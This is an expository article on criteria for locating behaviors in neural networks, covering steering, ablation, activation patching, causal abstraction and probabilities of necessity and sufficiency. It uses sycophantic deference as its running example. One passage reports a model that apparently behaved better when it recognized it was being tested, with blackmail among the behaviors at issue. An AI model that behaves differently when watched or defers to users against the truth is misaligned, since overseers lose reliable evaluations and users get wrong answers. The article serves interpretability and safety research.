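# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as criteria for localizing behaviors in neural networks

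## What it means to locate a behavior in a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining and altering its internal workings. Many of its findings are claims about where in a network a behavior is located. Researchers edit a network's activity at some place, observe that the network flatters less or refuses more, and conclude that flattery or refusal is located there. "Located" can mean at least four things, and an experiment that supports one of them may not establish the others.

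### The parts of a language model

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the structure of these networks. The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers then updates. Each layer contains attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The numbers computed during a run are called activations. They depend on the input, while the weights, which are learned in training, stay the same from one input to the next.

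Each attention head and MLP adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, describe one such stream for every token position. An opinion that a user states early in a prompt can therefore influence the model's next word only if attention heads carry some information about it to the final position, where the model produces that word.

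The residual stream at one position has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in this space is a fixed set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the activation's extent along that direction. Several directions together span a subspace. A single attention head often reads from and writes to subspaces of only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write to parts of the stream that do not overlap.

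A localization claim names a site, meaning a layer, head, direction or subspace at stated token positions. The choice of site is already a guess about how to divide the network up. No set of axes in the residual stream is special, so the researcher has to choose them. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. Individual neurons often take part in representing several unrelated concepts, and attention heads may be no better as units. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences, where the correct computation was known in advance and consisted of several independent updates. The trained models represented the independent quantities in separate subspaces, but the updates did not have to fall into separate heads, because the task constrained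 only the heads' combined contribution.

### Behaviors and stored facts

Much early work on locating behaviors studied factual recall, where each test has one prompt and one correct next token. Given "The capital of France is", for example, a model should continue with "Paris", and a researcher can ask which activations make it produce "Paris" rather than "Berlin".

A behavior, or disposition, is a pattern across many inputs, and it comes in degrees. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, adding a user's statement of belief in a randomly chosen wrong answer. The models picked the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. This figure includes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often the user's opinion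 displaced a correct answer. Claims of expertise by the user shifted a model's rate by 4.4% at most, while putting the belief in the first person instead of the third raised agreement by 13.6% on average. Because the rate depends on wording, researchers who want to locate this behavior in a network first have to specify which inputs count as occasions for it.

Judging a behavior is harder than checking a fact. Flattery in a review of someone's essay may emerge over several paragraphs, and a person or another model has to grade it. Experimenters often avoid this problem by measuring a single token instead. Wang and colleagues asked for one capital letter, partly to avoid subjective grading by a language model. A single letter is easier to score, but a site that controls the choice of letter may not control deference in a long conversation.

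### Four claims in one word

In the weakest sense, a behavior is localized at a site if an observer can read it off from the activity there. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that probes could predict when a model would give up a correct answer after a user disagreed, and that the most predictive signal lay in a small subset of heads in the middle layers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with the word.

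A stronger claim is that one can control the behavior by intervening at the site. The same work on sycophancy shifted activations along the directions the probes had found, and the models reversed themselves less often. The largest and most stable gains came from the heads the probes had picked out. Engineers usually want control, but achieving it does not show what the model does without the intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) describes an extreme case, in which the intervention edits activations that have the same value on every input. Shifting them might change the output a great deal, but they cannot explain why the model behaves differently on one ordinary input than on another.

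Another claim is that the model's own computation of the behavior passes through the site. On ordinary inputs, whatever makes the model defer in one case and stand firm in another would have to reach the output through that site. This is a claim about mechanism, and probably what most readers take "localized" to mean.

The most demanding claim is that the computation passes through the site and nowhere else. This is false if the network has redundant sites, each able to produce the behavior when another is missing. A monitor or safety edit at one location depends on this claim, since the behavior could continue through a second route after the first is blocked.

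Even the exclusive claim can be true but uninformative. Everything a model outputs at a given position passes through the residual stream at that position after the last layer, and through nowhere else. So deference is located there, along with arithmetic, French grammar and everything else the model does. A useful localization has to pick out a site that carries the behavior in question but doesn't carry all the model's other behaviors too.

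### Causes as things one can intervene on

Moving from reading to control, and from control to mechanism, means making causal claims. Most of this research relies on interventionism, an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in somewhat different forms. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, at least in the circumstances of interest. The definition depends heavily on what counts as an intervention.

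The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses two examples to show why. In the first, a falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, but moving the barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Observing a value is different from setting it. In the second, a drug has no effect of its own, but patients recover faster when a doctor gives it to them because the act of treatment has a placebo effect. Manipulating a supposed cause can therefore change the outcome by a route that bypasses that cause.

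Woodward's conditions exclude both mistakes. An intervention on X with respect to Y must

- take over X completely, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it;
- influence Y only by way of X;
- have no cause of its own that also affects Y by another route; and
- leave Y's other causes as they were, except those that lie on the path from X to Y.

Pearl reaches a similar result with equations. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ for the distribution of Y when someone sets X to x. This can differ from $P(Y \mid X=x)$, the distribution of Y when someone only observes that X equals x.

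A neural network fits this scheme unusually well. Every activation is a variable, and the formula that computes it from earlier activations is its equation. Stanford AI Lab notes in an introduction to causal methods for explaining AI that deep learning models are closed, deterministic systems in which all the causal relations between components are known. A programmer can overwrite any activation during a run, let the rest of the network compute as usual, and repeat the run as often as needed, whereas a neuroscientist can rarely change one group of cells and be sure of having changed nothing else directly.

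Interventions on a network's activations meet Woodward's conditions almost automatically, but interventions on the concepts researchers name those activations after may not. Suppose researchers call the value at a site "deference", but the vector they write there also carries information about how hard the question is. The intervention changes only the activation at that site, yet it changes more than deference. The placebo problem therefore returns at the level of the concept, because the information about difficulty could be what changes the network's behavior.

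### Three ways to edit a site

Let $h(x)$ be the value of a site when the network runs on input $x$, and let the arrow mean "replace with, then run the rest of the network".

Steering adds a chosen vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h(x) \leftarrow h(x) + \alpha v$$

It answers the question of whether pushing the site in this direction makes the behavior more or less likely.

Ablation removes what the site carries by writing in a value $c$ that has nothing to do with the current input:

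$$h(x) \leftarrow c$$

Ablation replaces a site's value with zero, an average over many inputs, or the site's value on an unrelated input, and tests whether the behavior persists. Geiger and colleagues observe that ablation can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how.

An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, runs the network on a base input $b$ while the site takes the value it has on a source input $s$:

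$$h(b) \leftarrow h(s)$$

An interchange intervention tests whether the site carries whatever makes the network respond differently to the source than to the base. When the site is a subspace, the intervention replaces only the part of the activation in that subspace: $h(b) \leftarrow h(b) + P(h(s) - h(b))$, where $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ are the activations on the base and source inputs and $P$ projects onto the subspace. Geiger (2023) stressed in the talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* that, unlike steering, an interchange intervention sets a site only to values that the site has on some real input.

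A toy example from Stanford AI Lab shows what an interchange intervention adds to ablation. A network correctly sums three numbers, and someone proposes that it adds the first two and stores the result in a particular hidden unit. The test is to run the network on 1, 3, 5 with that unit set to the value it had on 4, 5, 6. If the proposal is right, the unit now holds 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 1 + 3 = 4, and the network should output 9 + 5 = 14 instead of 9. Ablating the unit would probably have spoiled the sum too, but that would show only that the unit matters. With the interchange, the proposal predicts a specific wrong answer that few rival proposals would also predict. Causal abstraction, the formal theory behind this test, requires the network's behavior to match the proposal's predictions across a range of interventions.

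### The running example: a "defer" switch

The running example is deference, in which a model answers a question correctly when asked plainly but gives a wrong answer once the user has stated it. To isolate such cases, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, started with 2,476 science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU. They kept only those that a model answered correctly on its own, still answered correctly with the options rearranged, and got wrong after a user endorsed a wrong option. In one example, the correct answer is (D), helium, but the model answers (B), hydrogen, after the user writes "I believe the answer is (B)".

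The simplest explanation of deference is an internal switch. Let $A$ be the answer the model would give unprompted, $U$ the answer the user states, and $D$ a variable that is either on or off. The model outputs $U$ when $D$ is on and $A$ when $D$ is off. Localizing deference would then mean finding the site that holds $D$.

Interchange interventions can reveal almost nothing about where a behavior arises if they swap activations too late in the network. Wang and colleagues studied deference in Llama 3.1 8B by swapping activations between plain prompts and prompts with an opinion. Inserting plain activations into opinion runs cut deference by 36%, and inserting opinion activations into plain runs raised it to 47%. But they made these swaps at layer 32 of 32, where the model has nearly finished computing its answer. We would expect the same result if the swap simply carried over a completed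 answer, so it provides little evidence about where deference arises.

Chen and colleagues added a control for this problem. In a third kind of prompt they stated no opinion and exchanged the letters of two options, so that the correct letter changed for an innocent reason. They then inserted activations from the plain run into each of the other two and measured how far the original letter recovered, on a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

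$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the logit of the original letter minus the logit of the letter that replaced it, and "target" refers to the run receiving the activations. In Llama, recovery on the relabeled prompts stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped, while recovery on the prompts with an opinion began to rise around layer 12. Information specific to the user's opinion therefore reaches the final position several layers before the model retrieves any answer. The researchers traced this information to a small set of early attention heads. Ablating these heads removed most of the deference and barely lowered accuracy on plain questions.

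These heads are a much better candidate for a location than the last layer, but they do not look like a switch. Probes could recover from their output which answer the user had named, and an on-off variable would not contain that. Swapping in activations from a plain run cannot distinguish a switch from a copy of the user's answer, since turning off the switch and erasing the answer should both restore the correct letter. A better test uses two prompts in which the model defers, with the user naming (B) in the base prompt and (C) in the source prompt. If the heads hold the user's answer, $U$, the swap should change the output from (B) to (C), but if they hold the switch, $D$, it changes nothing, because the switch is on in both prompts.

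The heads involved also depend on the form of the pressure. When the user described the wrong answer without naming it, 8 of the 10 most influential heads were the same as when the user named it. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to 4 of 10, and several of the new heads carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. In the two other models Chen and colleagues examined, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal for a stated opinion was spread over more heads than in Llama.

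## The view that controlling a behavior is enough to locate it

Most steering research relies on a standard of evidence that *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) sets out in four steps. Researchers pick a candidate site by some heuristic, such as choosing the attention heads where a probe works best. They run the model on a set of inputs and record the activations there. Then they edit those activations and let the model produce new outputs. If the behavior changes as expected, they count this as evidence that the behavior is located at the site. The practice is older than the current interest in steering, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) lists many earlier studies that checked a proposed location by editing neurons, weights or directions there.

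There is a good case for this standard. On the interventionist account, a successful edit is evidence of causation, unlike a successful probe. A wrong guess will also usually fail the test, because the residual stream of a mid-sized model has about 4,000 numbers at each position, and a push in an arbitrary direction rarely produces the one change a researcher intended. If someone predicts that a particular push will make a model defer less, and it does so without making the model's other answers worse, that is some evidence for the guess behind the prediction. People also often want to locate a behavior so that they can control it.

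### How researchers build a steering vector

The most common method takes the difference between average activations on contrasting inputs. For deference, each pair might use one prompt in which the user states a wrong opinion, followed once by the answer that agrees with the user and once by an answer that doesn't. The researcher runs the model on both versions, records the activations at the answer, subtracts one from the other, and averages over all N pairs:

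$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right)$$

Here $x_i^+$ is the version of pair $i$ that shows the behavior and $x_i^-$ is the version that doesn't. In later runs, the researcher adds $\alpha v$ at the same layer, using a positive $\alpha$ to increase the behavior and a negative $\alpha$ to reduce it. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built a sycophancy vector this way from 900 pairs.

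The averaging matters because a single difference contains everything that distinguishes the two runs, including the letter of the answer. If the user names (B) in some pairs and (C) in others, the letters' contributions tend to cancel. Any consistent difference remains, even one the researcher didn't want. If the researcher had instead compared prompts that contain an opinion with prompts that don't, the vector would also reflect that one group of prompts was longer and written in the first person.

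### Controls that make the case stronger

If a vector drives a behavior, adding it at greater strength should produce more of that behavior, at least until the model breaks down. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports this pattern for refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 prompts at each of four strengths. With learned directions, the share of prompts the model refused rose from about 26% at the lowest strength to about 54% and then about 96%, where it leveled off. With a random direction, it stayed between 16% and 18% at every strength. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) also describes how adding a suitable direction induces refusal and removing it suppresses refusal.

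A random vector of the same size as the learned one is an easy control to beat. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles (the typical cosine between them is about 1/64), so a random vector is nearly unrelated to any particular thing the model represents. Raj added two harder controls. One used vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, which keeps the model's real activations but destroys the contrast. The other used directions that disturbed the model's unrelated outputs as much as the real vector did. The learned directions substantially outperformed all the controls, and Raj takes this as a sign that the effects depend on those directions rather than on disturbance in general.

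Researchers also compare layers. Raj tried every layer with the vector added and subtracted, found where the two results differed most, and then tested nine strengths at each of the nine layers around that point. A peak at certain layers is better evidence than success at one layer chosen in advance, but it is ambiguous because the effect of steering depends on the layers that follow. The layer with the largest effect may just be the easiest place to steer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes steering at layer 40 of a model, chosen partly because the vector could still act on half the network from there.

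When there are many layers and strengths to choose from, some combination will look effective by chance. *From Behavior to Mechanism* guards against this by building the vector from half of its 100 items and testing it on the other half. It also includes a run at zero strength to detect differences caused by the software rather than the vector. Raj fixed the layer and strength before looking at the test data, and the effects carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets.

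Side effects are the most relevant to localization, since a useful location shouldn't carry everything else the model does. For each of seven behaviors in four models, Raj chose the steering strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three general tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. On fresh data, 37.5% of the settings chosen under the 1-point limit still shifted the behavior and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% for the 3-point limit and 76.8% for the 5-point limit. The rule was strict because it used the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so a harmless setting could fail the 1-point limit through noise. But some settings that passed still damaged abilities outside the three tests, and effects on multiple-choice questions carried over unevenly to free-form writing. Steering one behavior could also change another, and the angle between their vectors only modestly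 predicted this, so a researcher can't rule it out by checking that the vectors point in different directions.

Failure to steer is harder to interpret than success. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning that adding a steering vector produced the opposite of the intended effect. This could mean that the site is wrong, or only that the vector is poor.

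### Evidence that the choice of site matters

To support a claim about location, researchers need to compare interventions at different sites, because comparing one vector with another tests only the direction of the intervention. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) compares sites in three models that generate music from a text prompt by starting with noise and refining it in steps. In these models, the prompt influences the music through a set of cross-attention layers.

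The researchers first used interchange interventions to find the layers that mattered. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as a female or a male voice, and ran the model on one prompt while a single layer received the other. They scored each layer by how much of the full change it produced alone:

$$I(l) = \frac{s_{l} - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{all}} - s_{\text{none}}}$$

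Here $s$ measures how well the audio matches the new concept when layer $l$, no layer, or every layer receives the new prompt. They used up to 256 prompts per concept with eight random starting points each, and kept the layers whose average score across concepts was at least 0.10.

They then built mean-difference vectors and steered at three sets of sites: all the cross-attention layers, only the layers they had found, and all the layers except those. Their score is higher when an edit adds the concept and preserves the rest of the track. The table gives averages over four concepts (piano, tempo, mood and female vocals).

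| Model | Layers found | Steering all layers | Steering only the found layers | Steering all the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | 7 of 64 | 0.149 | 0.406 | 0.031 |
| Stable Audio Open | 3 of 24 | 0.310 | 0.334 | 0.158 |
| Ace-Step | 2 of 24 | 0.055 | 0.083 | 0.021 |

A larger test on Ace-Step, with nine concepts, gave 0.104 for the two found layers and 0.075 for all layers, a gain of 39%. The standard errors (0.019 and 0.016) are large compared with that difference, but they probably reflect variation among very different concepts as well as measurement noise. In a listening study, 32 people judged how seamlessly the edit added the concept. They preferred the localized version in 47% of comparisons and the all-layer version in 15%.

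These results are good evidence that the choice of site matters, especially because two different interventions agree. Swapping in activations from another prompt identified the layers, and adding a vector usually worked best in the same layers. In AudioLDM2, however, steering tempo in every layer except the identified ones scored 0.201, close to the 0.236 for steering all layers. In Stable Audio Open, steering piano in all layers scored slightly higher than steering only the identified layers (0.792 to 0.742), and steering only the other layers still scored 0.383. Some concepts can therefore be steered through other layers too. The layers that weren't steered also kept running as usual, so the comparison shows where steering takes effect but not what the model would do without those layers.

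The layers the researchers found are also not very selective. The same few handle voices, tempo, mood, instruments and genre, and the researchers searched only the layers where text enters the model. They may have located where the prompt takes effect, rather than layers specific to piano or jazz. Staniszewski and colleagues note that studies of image generators found largely separate components for different kinds of concept.

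Restricting the edit didn't help every method. Concept Sliders, which trains small changes to the model's weights, scored 21% lower when confined to the layers identified earlier. The researchers attribute this to the training adding new mechanisms instead of using existing ones. If so, a trained edit can succeed at a site for reasons that have little to do with the model's own computation. Wang and Veitch report that optimized edits at random attention heads often work as well as edits at carefully chosen ones.

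Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, compared sites on a much smaller scale, the individual numbers within an activation. For each number, they counted how often it was higher on a correct answer than on the matching wrong answer. They selected at most 100 numbers with the most consistent differences and scaled them up or down during later runs. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised average accuracy on five commonsense and math tests from 78.21% to 83.96%. Selecting the numbers at random raised it to 79.08%, a gain about 15% as large.

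The choice of numbers accounted for most of the benefit. These particular numbers may not have been special, though, since choosing by the size of the difference instead of its consistency still gave 83.12% accuracy. Either the two rules pick many of the same numbers or different sets work almost equally well, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures alone. The experiment also measured right answers, which is different from measuring a disposition like deference.

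Feng and colleagues also found large differences within single components. In one attention head of Llama 2 7B, steering just one of its 128 numbers raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.52% to 74.53%, while steering the whole head raised it to 73.70% at best. Steering some of the other numbers made the model worse. A researcher who tested only the whole head would have concluded that steering it helps, without learning that steering some parts of it does harm.

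### The pragmatic argument

Someone could accept all these gaps and still argue that control is what matters. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind in December 2025, argues along similar lines. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely but was disappointed with the progress. It now judges research by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. A proxy task is good if success on it would persuade you that you were closer to the goal.

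Part of the argument comes from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which the researchers spent much of 2024 using to break activations down into many features they hoped would be interpretable. Technical scores improved, but the researchers couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they tested whether classifiers built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better, and found that they mostly didn't.

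The team's main example of success is a steering experiment at Anthropic. In pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognizing when it was being tested. When the researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model, but on the pragmatic view they didn't need to understand more.

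This is a strong argument against demanding a full mechanism before anyone uses a steering vector. Mechanism still matters, and the team doesn't claim otherwise. It counts predicting what an intervention will do as a proxy task, so a claim about mechanism can be supported in the same way as any other. The Sonnet example depends on such a claim, because if the vector also contained something related to misbehavior, subtracting it could have caused the 8% instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind raises this possibility and thinks it unlikely. It also reports that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing out blackmail, one of the behaviors at issue. Controlling what the model said about being tested didn't show what else each vector had changed, and we need to know that to learn how the model acts when it believes the situation is real.

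Successful steering with good controls establishes control, one of the four meanings of "localized", for the models, inputs and strengths tested. The site is usually readable too, because a vector that separates fresh examples can also serve as a probe. But successful steering doesn't establish that the model's own computation passes through the site, because a push can work at a site that never varies on ordinary inputs, or because it is larger than anything the model produces there by itself. It also doesn't show that the site is the only one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* makes the similar point that changing a behavior by editing a component doesn't show that editing that component was necessary.

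## The view that a location must be both necessary and sufficient

Researchers can strengthen the evidence from steering by adding the opposite experiment. If writing something into a site makes a model defer, they can also remove it and see whether the model stops deferring. On this view, a behavior is located at a site only when the site is both sufficient and necessary for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, recommends both tests for judging whether a component is causally responsible for a behavior.

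In logic, a single exception shows that a condition isn't necessary. Neural networks have exceptions everywhere, so the standard has to allow for degrees, as Pearl's probabilities of causation do.

### Two probabilities and how they combine

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) defines them for a cause X and an effect Y, each either true or false. For a network, let $x$ mean that a site carries the supposed cause of a behavior, and $x'$ that it doesn't. Let $y$ mean that the model shows the behavior, and $y'$ that it doesn't. $Y_x$ is the value Y would have if someone set X to true, and $Y_{x'}$ is the value if someone set X to false.

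The probability of necessity looks only at cases where the cause and the effect both occurred. It is the share of them in which the effect would have been absent without the cause:

$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid x, y)$$

The probability of sufficiency looks only at cases where neither occurred. It is the share of them in which introducing the cause would have produced the effect:

$$PS = P(Y_x = \text{true} \mid x', y')$$

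PN and PS concern different inputs, so one can be high while the other is low. The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS, covers all inputs. It is the share in which Y would respond both ways, present with the cause and absent without it:

$$PNS = P(Y_x = \text{true},\ Y_{x'} = \text{false}) = P(x,y)\,PN + P(x',y')\,PS$$

The sum holds because any input that would respond both ways must fall into one of two groups in the ordinary run. Either the site is on and the behavior is present, or the site is off and the behavior is absent. PN is the probability that an input in the first group would lose the behavior with the site off, and PS is the probability that an input in the second group would gain it with the site on. Inputs where the site is on without the behavior, or the behavior occurs with the site off, can't respond both ways, so they add nothing to the sum.

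The argument assumes that setting X to the value it already has changes nothing. This is trivially true for a true-or-false variable, but it can fail in a network, because "on" can stand for many different vectors and swapping one for another may change the output.

Either probability can also be undefined. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) analyzes an example in which a bank discriminates by gender. The PS of one applicant's gender is undefined because it depends on women with bad credit who get a loan, and the example contains none. Similarly, if a model defers on every test prompt, there are no prompts on which to measure PS.

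### What average effects leave open

A medical trial that gives a drug to one random group and withholds it from another yields two averages, $P(Y_x = \text{true})$ and $P(Y_{x'} = \text{true})$. Tian and Pearl show that these averages bound PNS but do not constrain PN or PS, except in extreme cases such as an effect that never occurs without the cause.

Suppose that an effect occurs in 60% of cases when experimenters impose the cause and in 40% when they prevent it. In one population that fits these figures, 20% of cases show the effect only with the cause, 40% show it regardless and 40% never show it. The probability of necessity (PN) is 0 if, outside the experiment, the cause is present only in cases that show the effect regardless, and 1 if it is present only in cases that depend on it. The trial results would be the same in both situations because the experimenters assigned the cause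 themselves.

Tian and Pearl then add an assumption called monotonicity, which means that introducing the cause never removes the effect in any individual case. With this assumption, PNS equals the difference between the two averages, which is 0.2 in the example. PN and PS remain open, since the example already satisfies monotonicity. To calculate them, one also needs to know how often the cause and the effect occur together when nobody intervenes:

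$$PN = \frac{P(y) - P(Y_{x'} = \text{true})}{P(x,y)} \qquad PS = \frac{P(Y_x = \text{true}) - P(y)}{P(x',y')}$$

Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 treated patients died, compared with 14 of 1,000 untreated patients. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. PN is 1.0, so every user who died would have lived without the drug. The trial alone suggests that the drug rarely matters, and dividing the drug's excess deaths by all deaths among treated patients gives only 2/16, or 0.125.

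The trial shows that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug. Among the 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, 28 non-users died, which is also 1.4%. These 28 account for everyone who would die untreated, so none of the users would have died without the drug. PS is tiny by comparison, between 0.002 and 0.031 without assuming monotonicity and 0.002 with it.

Reporting only that ablating a site lowered a model's rate of deference from 50% to 40% leaves a similar gap. The model may have stopped deferring on 10 prompts in every 100, or it may have stopped on 30 and started on 20 others. Monotonicity would rule out the second possibility, but it isn't a safe assumption for networks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) mentions attention heads that consistently work against a task, so that disrupting them improves performance. Researchers can instead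 record the result for each prompt before and after the ablation and count the changes in both directions.

### Two hundred prompts

Steering or patching a behavior into prompts that lack it estimates PS, and ablating it or patching it out of prompts that show it estimates PN. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tests sufficiency by injecting features into neutral inputs, and necessity by removing them from inputs where a relation is already present. It measures both effects with a probe rather than by the model's output, so it makes no claim about what the model would output next.

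Suppose two sites, A and B, are both on in 100 prompts that show a behavior and both off in 100 that don't. If either site can usually produce the behavior alone, switching A on might produce it in 90 of the 100 prompts that lacked it. Switching A off might remove it in only 10 of the 100 that had it, because B is still on. If the behavior usually needs both sites instead, switching A on might produce it in only 10 prompts, because B is still off, and switching A off might remove it in 90.

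| | Behavior appears when A is switched on | Behavior disappears when A is switched off | PS | PN | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either site is enough | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both sites are required | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Each group is half of the prompts, so PNS is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5 in both networks. With redundant sites, the behavior occurs in 190 of the 200 prompts when A is forced on and in 90 when it is forced off. With jointly required sites, the figures are 110 and 10. The average effect is therefore also the same, a difference of 100 prompts, even though researchers should make opposite predictions about what a safety edit at A would do in the two networks. They have to report PN and PS separately to show which kind of network it is.

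Requiring each example to pass both tests is stricter than measuring PNS. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applies this stricter requirement to models that answer questions about images. The researchers kept questions that a model answered correctly with the original image but incorrectly with a plain grey one. They replaced selected components in the run on the original image to see whether the answer became incorrect. They then restored those components in the run on the grey image to see whether the correct answer returned. They report the rate for each test and a joint rate.

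If we treat the 200 prompts as 100 such pairs, at most 10 pairs can pass both tests in either network, so the joint rate is at most 0.1, while PNS is 0.5. PNS is higher because each prompt's ordinary run already meets half of what PNS requires, whereas a pair has to pass once with the rest of the network "on" and once with it "off". A low joint rate is a useful warning, but it doesn't distinguish redundant sites from jointly required ones.

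### OR circuits and AND circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the same contrast with two small circuits. In both, components A and B feed into C, and only C feeds into the output. C is active in the OR circuit if either A or B is active, and in the AND circuit only if both are. The researcher has a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behavior, and a similar corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't.

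Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary to maintain it. In the OR circuit, denoising A alone restores the behavior, but noising A alone does nothing because B is intact. In the AND circuit, denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. A researcher who runs only one test will miss both A and B in one of these circuits.

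Component C passes both tests in both circuits because everything goes through it. This bias toward bottlenecks is a drawback in a criterion for location. The last layer's residual stream at the final position, for example, would score close to 1 on both probabilities for almost any behavior a model shows in its next token. Necessity and sufficiency therefore can't replace the requirement that a site be selective.

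The standard also rejects sites that it arguably should accept. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that tests of this kind systematically miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect. In the OR circuit, A and B both contribute on ordinary inputs, yet neither is necessary. Noising A and B together does break the behavior, so we can locate it at the pair, but only if someone thinks to test that pair. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs of heads and far more sets of three or more.

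Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use less computation by searching for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then comparing the results. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to what they call ADDER gates, where each input contributes a separate amount. Both searches must use the same level of detail, or some ADDER connections will look like AND or OR connections. Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to recover redundant routes only in part or not at all.

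Addition can also look like AND or OR when the outcome is yes or no. Suppose that A and B each add 2 to the logit of the user's wrong answer. If the correct answer would otherwise lead by 1, either site alone is enough to make the model defer. If it would lead by 3, the model defers only when both sites contribute. The circuit is the same in both cases, but PN and PS change with the model's confidence in the correct answer. Easy questions could therefore suggest a different circuit from hard ones. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between logits while exploring a network, partly because a yes-or-no score can miss a component that matters but doesn't change the result. Here, that measure would show the same contribution of 2 from each site on every question.

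### Other meanings of the two words

Some researchers use "sufficient" in a stricter sense, to mean that a site can produce the behavior with the rest of the network disabled. Barez and colleagues define scores for both properties. Let $M$ measure how strongly the model shows the behavior, let $S$ be the site and $\bar{S}$ everything outside it, and let brackets mark the parts of the network whose activations the researcher replaces with reference values:

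$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[M(f_{[S]}(x))]}{\mathbb{E}[M(f(x))]} \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[M(f_{[\bar{S}]}(x))]}{\mathbb{E}[M(f(x))]}$$

This sufficiency score starts from prompts that show the behavior and removes everything except the site, whereas PS changes only the site on prompts that lack the behavior, so the rest of the network can still contribute. In the running example, suppose that a site holds a "defer" switch, and that the user has stated an answer but the model has kept its own. Turning on the switch makes the model give the user's answer, so PS is high. If we instead keep only the switch and disable everything else, the model no longer has the user's answer to defer to, so the switch fails the stricter test even though it does control whether the model defers.

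A similar point applies to components that work in sequence. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Copying the neuron's clean value into a run on random words is enough to restore "Prize", because that value already reflects the head's effect. If we keep only the neuron and let it compute from replaced inputs, the model no longer predicts "Prize". Intervening on the neuron is therefore sufficient to restore the prediction, but the full computation also needs the head and both words.

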